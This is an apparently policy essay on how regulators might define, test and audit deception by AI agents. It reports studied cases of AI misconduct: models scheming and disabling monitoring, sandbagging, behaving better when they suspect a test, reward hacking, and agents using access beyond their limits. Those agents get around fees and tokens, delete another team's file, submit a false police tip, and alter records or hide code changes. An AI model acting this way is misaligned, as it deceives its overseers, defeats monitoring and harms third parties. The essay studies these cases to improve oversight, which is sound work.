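The coding rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) exclude fiction because it does not mislead anyone who knows it is fiction. They also exclude ordinary mistakes and plans to deceive that a model considers but abandons. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), however, measures lies against what the assistant believes by default, even when the model is playing someone else. By that standard, the line about fruit juice would be a lie if the user had asked the model to *play* the doctor. This makes sense for engineers who want to know whether a detector responds to falsehood or to tone, but it would be a poor legal rule because the user asked for the falsehood and knows it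 is false.

Researchers also disagree about whether a confident error counts as deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) separates "behavioral" deception from "strategic" deception, which is directed at a goal, and lists false claims about the world as a category common to both. A user who misses a deadline because of a chatbot's false claim suffers the same harm in either case. However, correcting an error requires better information, while a false report calls for closer supervision, so a law that treats them alike will often require the wrong response.

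Regulators are most concerned about false reports. Every definition can cover them, but most require a condition, such as a pattern, a purpose or a catastrophic risk, and developers and regulators would disagree about those conditions.

### Why a bare capability trigger catches every leading model

Park and colleagues want regulators to treat any AI system "capable of deception" as high-risk or unacceptable-risk by default. To write the doctor's line convincingly, a model has to produce a plausible falsehood and keep track of which characters know it is false. To negotiate for someone buying a car, it has to hide the buyer's top price from the seller. A model that can do these things has the skills it needs to mislead a supervisor. Starace and colleagues similarly conclude from the experimental literature that any sufficiently capable model will be able to deceive, even if nobody trained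 it to.

Developers can't easily remove the ability to deceive by filtering the training data, as the makers of Evo 2 tried to do with viruses. Filtering out deception would remove most novels, much of history and a good deal of law, and the resulting language model would probably be bad at recognising phishing emails. Sahbane and colleagues' second game shows the problem on a small scale. Their agent could score only by influencing the other player, so when they removed its incentive to do so, it stopped deceiving but also learned nothing.

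A trigger that every leading model meets does not help a regulator choose among them. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations already covers much the same group, and applying it requires no test for deception. Park and colleagues could reasonably reply that if all leading models carry the risk, all their developers should have duties. That is a good argument for general duties, which the EU has since adopted, but regulators must still decide which models need additional ones.

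### A propensity threshold

One fix is to measure how often a model deceives without being asked to, and to impose duties on developers whose models exceed a set rate. Ren and colleagues argue that safety risks come from propensities such as dishonesty, which can persist however capable a model is. This kind of threshold would exclude deception that users request, such as for fiction or negotiation, and would give developers a reason to make their models more honest.

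A model's measured rate of deception depends largely on the test conditions, which the tester chooses. A model may behave better in a test if it can distinguish the test from ordinary use. Establishing a low rate also requires many tasks. To be 95% confident that a model files false reports less than once in 10,000 tasks, a tester needs about 30,000 tasks without a false report. If customers give the model ten million tasks a day, a rate of one in 10,000 still means 1,000 false reports daily.

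Regulators can answer much of this objection by sampling real work after release. Customers' tasks provide the test conditions, and the high volume of use that makes even a low rate of deception dangerous also produces enough cases to measure it. Sampling works less well for a model that deceives only on rare, important occasions, because a random sample will probably contain none of them.

### A severity condition

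Legislators can instead limit a law to deception that threatens serious harm, as SB 53 does with its reference to catastrophic risk. This excludes bluffs, stories and white lies, and keeps the number of reports small enough for officials to read.

But it may be unclear at the time how serious a lie is. An agent that hides two failed tests in a shopping app has endangered nobody, but it may do the same in software that runs a hospital. If developers report only the hospital case, the state misses the earlier warning. The developer is also the first to judge how severe an incident is, and has an obvious interest in finding it minor.

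The best answer is to define severity by the subject of the deception, which people can list in advance, rather than by its predicted consequences. A false statement about safety tests, monitoring, access permissions or the model's own abilities would count as severe in any setting, because supervisors rely on such statements to detect other problems. This definition would exclude the shopping app but include an agent that lied about switching off a log, even if no harm followed.

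### Deception that auditors cannot detect

A third possibility is to impose the heavier duties once a model can deceive without auditors noticing. Starace and colleagues propose something similar for research that builds deceptive systems. They define four levels of risk, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and reserve the highest for cases that include mechanisms "designed or optimized to evade detection". Research at that level would require notice to a regulator and outside security audits. They assign this level to a study in which language models used careful phrasing to change how readers would interpret legislation while keeping every sentence literally accurate, so a fact-checker would have found no errors.

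This trigger targets the most dangerous models, since auditors can manage deception they can catch. But it seems self-defeating, because auditors can't count deception they can't detect. A clean audit is equally consistent with an honest model and one that deceives very well. A developer could even stay below the threshold by hiring auditors who rarely look closely enough to have doubts.

Planting lies gets around this problem. A separate team trains or instructs copies of the model to deceive about facts the team already knows, mixes the results with honest work, and gives everything to auditors who don't know which is which. If the auditors find 80 of 100 planted lies, their miss rate is 20%, and a regulator can set a limit on that rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving, whom Shkolnikov cites, call for a similar standard in testing lie detectors, using models that demonstrably hold information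 contrary to what they say. The method measures the auditors as well as the model, which is appropriate because better auditing makes the same model safer to use. Its weakness is that planted lies may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

### The same problem in the pathogen rules

A similar problem arose in drafting the pathogen rules, because harmless experiments routinely produce outcomes such as altered host range. The rules therefore include a second test, for serious harm. In the 2026 policy, that test depends so heavily on the word "could" that tuberculosis researchers cannot tell whether the policy covers them.

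The definition of deception needs a second test for the same reason. "Could cause serious harm" would be as hard to apply to a chatbot as to a bacterium. A list of subjects is more predictable. It can miss what nobody foresaw, but the ways people supervise a model change more slowly than the harms it might do.

### A draft definition

A workable rule could combine parts of all three repairs. The definition might read:

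> A model makes a deceptive report if its account to the people supervising its work would lead a careful reader to believe something false about what it did, found or can do, when the task record available to it showed otherwise.

The developer would report every case of deception about safety tests, monitoring or access permissions. For deception about anything else, it would have to do further testing only if the rate in sampled work exceeded a limit, such as one in 1,000 tasks. Outside auditors would check that rate, after being tested with planted lies to measure how many they miss. Deception in tests designed to provoke it would not count towards the limit, as under SB 53.

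The definition covers the false report about the tests and also an agent that runs one test out of fifty and writes "every test I ran passed", which is true but misleading. It leaves out the bluff and the story because neither misleads a supervisor. It also leaves out the wrong tax deadline because nothing in the record contradicted it.

Some careless agents would also meet this definition. An agent that misread its log would have made a deceptive report without any motive, and its developer could fairly object to the word "deceptive". The report still misled the supervisor, so it is worth counting. Shkolnikov's comparison of errors in both directions can help decide what to do next. Suppose auditors look at 500 tasks that failed and 500 that succeeded. If the agent reports success on 40 of the failures and failure on 38 of the successes, it is unreliable. If the figures are 40 and 2, its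 errors favour the answer that wins approval. Even that doesn't prove that the agent has a strategy, since it may have learned from text in which most reports announce success, but the developer would know which problem to investigate first.

The definition misses other conduct that a regulator would want to know about. It does not cover a scam aimed at the public, which fraud law and the AI Act's prohibition address in part. It usually misses sandbagging, which the EU code names, because a record of poor answers seldom shows that the model could have given better ones. Only further training or stronger prompting can reveal that. The definition would also miss an agent that altered the log before writing its report, so the developer would have to keep a copy of the log where the agent could not reach it.

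## Since 2024: testing models for deception

A regulator who set a limit on deceptive reports would need a test that gives similar results no matter who runs it. Since 2024, researchers have built several kinds of tests for deception. Some put a model in a situation where deception gives it an advantage and record what it does, some compare its statements with its beliefs, and some look for signs of deceit in its internal activity. These tests have shown that models can deceive, but passing them is much weaker evidence that a particular model doesn't.

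### Scheming in staged scenarios

In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, published six tests of "scheming", meaning covertly pursuing a goal that the developers don't share. In a typical test, the instructions gave the model a goal, and documents it read during the task showed that its developers wanted something else. The model could then act in secret, for instance by disabling a monitoring system, or carry on openly.

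Five leading models of the time schemed in at least one test. OpenAI's o1 was the most persistent. After scheming, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers to follow-up questions. In a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, models read that their developers would remove their arithmetic skills if they scored too well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of the problems right when it had a reason to do well and 34% when it had a reason to do badly.

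These results showed that the models could scheme. Many of the tests told the model to achieve its goal at all costs, which few customers do, so the rates are poor evidence of how often a model would scheme in ordinary work. The models are also two years old, and a regulator today could use the design of the tests but not the rates they produced.

Critics still object to staged scenarios. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described one in which Claude kept raising the alarm about a failed safety test after a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. The Bureau questioned what such scenarios can prove, while the lead researcher said the findings still exposed serious gaps in control and accountability. A forum post, *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, suggests narrowing the disagreement by measuring how strongly a prompt pushes a model to act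 and comparing contrived prompts with those that businesses write. If a test prompt pushed no harder than a typical business prompt, a regulator could reasonably treat the result as evidence of propensity.

### Separating honesty from accuracy

The MASK benchmark uses questions instead of long scenarios. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes it as more than 1,500 hand-picked examples with six kinds of pressure to lie:

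- a situation that gives the model a reason to misstate a well-known fact;
- private instructions that contain a fact and encourage a false account of it;
- a falsehood the model has already told, which it can repeat or correct;
- a request that tempts it to invent or alter statistics;
- a half-written draft that contains falsehoods and needs finishing;
- a direct request for disinformation.

To measure honesty, the tester compares the model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral question about the same fact. Comparing the neutral answer with the truth measures accuracy. The tester skips the neutral question when the model's instructions already state the fact.

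Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Most leading models scored well on older tests of truthfulness but often lied under pressure. A high score for factual accuracy is therefore not evidence of honesty, though a regulator could easily accept it as such from a developer.

MASK has a different weakness as a legal test, because its overall score combines conduct that a law should treat differently. A model that writes disinformation on request is obeying its user, whereas one that repeats its own earlier falsehood is closer to an agent that falsely reports passing its tests. An auditor would need a separate score for each of its six categories. Most of the questions also concern facts about the world, but supervisors mainly need to know whether a model describes its own work truthfully. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests this more directly, with agents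 that use software tools. It treats falsification, concealment and equivocation as separate targets, so a report can count as deceptive because of what it leaves out.

### Training against scheming

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo published a study of whether training could reduce this behaviour. They measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The researchers wrote principles against scheming and trained models to reason about them before acting. In 26 tests that differed from the training material, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

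This roughly thirtyfold improvement is good evidence that developers can change a propensity without removing the underlying ability. But a few serious failures remained. The researchers also found that the models sometimes reasoned that they were probably being tested, which made covert actions less likely. They could not rule out that this awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement.

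A model that recognises tests could deceive much more often in use than in testing. Suppose it recognises a share r of its tests, never deceives in those, and deceives at rate p in the rest. The tester observes a deception rate of (1 − r) × p. If r is 80% and p is 5%, the observed rate is 1%, but the rate in customers' work, which contains few tests, could be close to 5%. The tester can't simply correct the figure, because nobody knows r for most models and a model can suspect a test without saying so in its written reasoning.

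A model's belief that it is being tested does not explain all its good or bad behaviour, however. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined attacks on real systems by Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic reported that when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

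### What 300 clean trials show

Even a model that never recognises a test can pass by luck. If it deceives with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no deception in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For 300 trials:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If a model makes no deceptive reports in 300 trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate of deceptive reports is not much above 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials with no deceptive reports.

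"Independent" is the hard part. Suppose the 300 trials are really 30 scenarios repeated ten times each. A model that behaves well in a scenario once will probably do so again, so the repeats add less information than new scenarios would. Statisticians commonly approximate the effective number of trials as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 55, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5%. If repeats always come out the same, only 30 trials count and the bound is nearly 10%. A developer could truthfully announce 300 clean trials in all these cases.

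### Detectors that read internal activity

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to choosing each word. Researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, to recognise patterns in those numbers that tend to accompany deception. The simplest kind calculates

score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are values learned from examples labelled honest or deceptive, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A score near 1 suggests deception. The attraction for an auditor is that a probe doesn't depend on the model confessing or writing down its plans.

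Early probes were trained on narrow sets of lies, and it is unclear how well their results carry over to other kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for particular types of deception and ranked them by how well they detected each type. For 8 of the 16 types, the probe trained for that type was among the three best at detecting it. With one probe per type, random ranking would produce this result for about three types, so specialised training helps but is far from reliable. Many of the probes did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which suggests they had partly learned a signal common to several kinds of deceptive intent.

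That study ran its main detection tests on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, in conversations and question-answering. A regulator would most want to check the reports of agents that plan and use tools. The paper says it is unclear whether the findings apply to such agents, whose deception may involve different mechanisms.

*Telling FIBS* makes a more favourable case for probes. Its researchers trained them on a wider range of falsehoods than earlier work had used, then tested them on material unlike the training examples, including long records of agents at work and models lying about a hidden goal. They conclude that probes can detect sabotage and can catch deception that the model never puts into words. Testing on unfamiliar material is the right approach, because a regulator can't know in advance what form a lie will take.

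Interpreting a probe's score still requires human judgement. *AgentDecept* cites earlier findings that detectors' performance varies with the setting and the type of lie, and critiques of treating a probe's score as direct access to a model's beliefs. Activations also differ between models, so an auditor would have to train a new probe for each one and measure its error rate again.

### False alarms

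A regulator needs more than a detector's error rates to judge how far to trust an alarm. Suppose the regulator tests 100 models with a detector that has 95% sensitivity, meaning it flags 95% of the models that exceed the legal limit, and 95% specificity, meaning it clears 95% of those that don't.

| | 10 models exceed the limit | 2 models exceed the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct alarms | 95% of 10 = 9.5 | 95% of 2 = 1.9 |
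| False alarms | 5% of 90 = 4.5 | 5% of 98 = 4.9 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 9.5 / 14 = 68% | 1.9 / 6.8 = 28% |

The test is equally good in both columns, but in the second, nearly three-quarters of the accused developers have done nothing wrong. If training makes models more honest, a smaller share of the alarms will be correct, even if the test stays the same.

Requiring a model to fail a second, independent test before it is flagged would reduce false alarms. If two models in 100 exceed the limit, about 88% of the models that failed both tests would really exceed it. However, the pair of tests would miss almost 10% of the models over the limit, up from 5% with one test. These figures hold only if the two tests' errors are independent, and running the same flawed scenario twice would mostly repeat the first error.

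The problem is worse when a detector checks individual reports, because most are honest. If one report in 10,000 is deceptive, a detector with the same 95% rates raises about 500 false alarms for each deceptive report it catches. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would raise about ten false alarms for each correct one. So a probe is useful for choosing which reports a person should read, but a fine or a ban should be based on what that person finds in the record.

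### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

The security startup Gray Swan launched the most recent public comparison of leading models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

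Faisal reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

The tracker can separate the best models from the worst, but it is less useful for enforcing a precise limit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If the law set a limit of 5%, nobody could tell from this test whether Opus 5.5 complied, though Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly would not.

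Cheating rates also vary greatly with the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), an article from the security company Dreadnode, audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When models were not told to avoid cheating, 37.1% of their passes involved it, mostly by finding published solutions or reading the answer from the test's files. The models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, so about 15% of all runs were passes obtained by cheating. An earlier check by NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark.

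Both figures could be right, because the audits covered different models and conditions. NIST says its figures show what its review tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". Kouremetis also found that adding strict instructions cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under some instructions. The study's 1,518 runs amount to one for each combination of model, task and instruction, so some of the variation between models could be due to chance.

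The presence of other agents matters even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents could see an empty record of their teammates' work, 33% cheated in the first round. When they saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

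An audit that tests agents one at a time could therefore certify a model that behaves badly when companies use it in teams of agents. Any legal limit on such behavior has to specify the setting in which it is measured as well as the permitted rate.

### Why cheating is not deception

Cheating means breaking a rule or exploiting a gap in one, and it is deception only if it also gives somebody a false belief. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, classifies an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or the rules explicitly prohibit it. An agent that looks up the answer, says so in its report and asks whether this was acceptable has cheated without deceiving its supervisor.

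An agent can also deceive without cheating. It might follow every rule, fail to find a bug, and report that it checked the whole program when it had checked only half. The tracker's measure of cheating might not detect this.

Cheating and deception often occur together, because passing off a shortcut as real work usually leaves a false impression. All five models in the institute's study cheated in cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When testers asked about it afterwards, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time. Some of the other answers may have been deceptive, and others may have reflected a different reading of the rules. Telling them apart requires the record of what each model had read and done.

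Cheating may still be a useful warning sign, much as virus growth was a proxy for danger in the Wuhan grant. Faisal reports that Anthropic's research in August 2026 found that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. A regulator could use a high cheating rate to decide which models need a deception audit, but it shouldn't report that rate as the audit's result.

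### Evidence from real use and real websites

Developers have begun to publish rates of dishonest behaviour from monitoring as well as from tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of completions, or two in a million, and no long-term strategic deception. A completion is a single output, and an agent may produce dozens in one job. At 50 per job, the reported rate would mean at most one dishonest act in 10,000 jobs. The figure includes only what the monitor caught, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

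The clearest evidence that a model can do harm without deception is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The incidents happened during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. Anthropic called the conduct misaligned but said Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions", so even a perfect test for deception would have cleared Claude in all four incidents.

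Anthropic found three of these incidents in an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts. While gathering material to share with METR, the outside evaluator, it discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these and found no further cases as serious. Reviewing records on this scale is therefore possible, but the filter would have missed any misconduct that left no sign of internet access, and the review relied on the developer's own model.

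In October Anthropic disclosed less severe cases, which its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some involved American government sites, and the company said the impact was minimal. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company called most of the behaviour "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task.

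One case is harder to classify. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The site contained no description of a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Claude's instructions banned actions such as creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

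Anthropic concluded that Claude had probably been producing sample content "rather than trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported the police's objection that the model had passed off "fabricated information" as an account from someone who knew about a killing. Both descriptions can be true. A definition of deception based on effects might cover the tip if it were part of a pattern, since the content was false and could have misled a detective, but a definition based on purpose would not. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic did not discover it until September 28, 72 days later.

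A test by the AI Security Institute provides a clearer example of deception. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code, according to *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026). In separate case studies, Anthropic describes agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

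| Conduct | Did it break a rule or limit? | Did it mislead anyone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting data without paying the fee | Yes | No sign of it |
| Deleting another team's file to free up space | Yes | Only if the agent's report, or its silence, gave a false picture |
| Sending the police an invented tip | Not an explicit one | It could have; Anthropic saw no aim to mislead |
| Trying to trick a person into running code | Yes | It tried to |
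| Hiding a code change | Often | Yes, if a supervisor relied on the record |

Counting all five as deception would exaggerate how often models deceive, but requiring a proven motive would probably exclude the police tip, which the police had good reason to care about.

### What an audit standard would need

Current tests can justify a closer look at a model, and a transcript that shows deception is strong evidence whatever the overall rate of deception. But the tests aren't yet good enough to certify that a model is honest. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a laboratory that studies AI oversight, said the October disclosures underscored the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification", Bot Mutiny reported. A standard for such verification would have to settle at least five issues.

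A test for deception would start with fixed scenarios. Testers should write down the tasks, tools, instructions and scoring rules before they see any results, so that different laboratories run the same test. The scenarios should include ordinary work and teams of agents as well as situations that strongly reward deceit. Publishing the scenarios would let developers train on them, intentionally or not. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for that reason. A regulator could do the same and replace some items each year, keeping enough old ones to compare models over time.

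Repeat runs show whether a result is consistent, but the standard should require many scenarios before it requires many repeats. Developers should pass or fail on the upper end of the confidence interval for the deception rate, not on the average. Under a 5% limit, a model with a measured rate of 4% and an upper bound of 8% would need more testing before it passed. This puts the burden of uncertainty on developers and gives them a reason to pay for larger tests.

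Graders have to agree on what they saw, and a simple percentage can overstate their agreement. Suppose two people read 1,000 reports and each flags 20 as deceptive, but only ten of these are the same. They agree on 98% of the reports, mostly because both passed 970 of them, but on only half of those each flagged. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, is about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A standard could require a minimum kappa on a shared sample before anyone grades the rest.

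Automated graders need the same check. The AI Security Institute checked its AI monitor against cheating examples that people had identified, to estimate how many cases it missed, and still treats its published rates as lower bounds. NIST had people review every case its tool flagged, which removes false alarms but doesn't find the cases the tool missed. Testing the tool on planted lies would show how many it misses.

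Testers also need more access than a public website provides, since sending messages there doesn't let them see the agent's full log or train a probe on its activations. The standard should give testers the same version that customers use, the complete records of its actions, any written reasoning, and a random sample of real work with private details removed. It should also protect their right to publish the findings that decide the result, because METR's experience with Anthropic's redactions shows how little outsiders can check when those findings aren't published.

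Finally, the developer shouldn't choose the tester or be able to stop paying it after a bad result. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to developers. That is better than developers testing their own models, though Gray Swan could still lose a customer by publishing a poor score. A regulator could collect fees from all developers and assign the testers. It could also retest a random share of models that passed, as the pathogen board may do with scientists' negative attestations.

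If two people each spend ten minutes per report, grading 3,000 reports takes 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one person's work. Gray Swan's newest reports cover four models dated between November 12 and 18, 2026, so grading them all would take about two years of one person's work. In practice, AI graders would have to read most of the reports while people checked a sample, and the graders' measured error rate would limit how reliable the audit could be.
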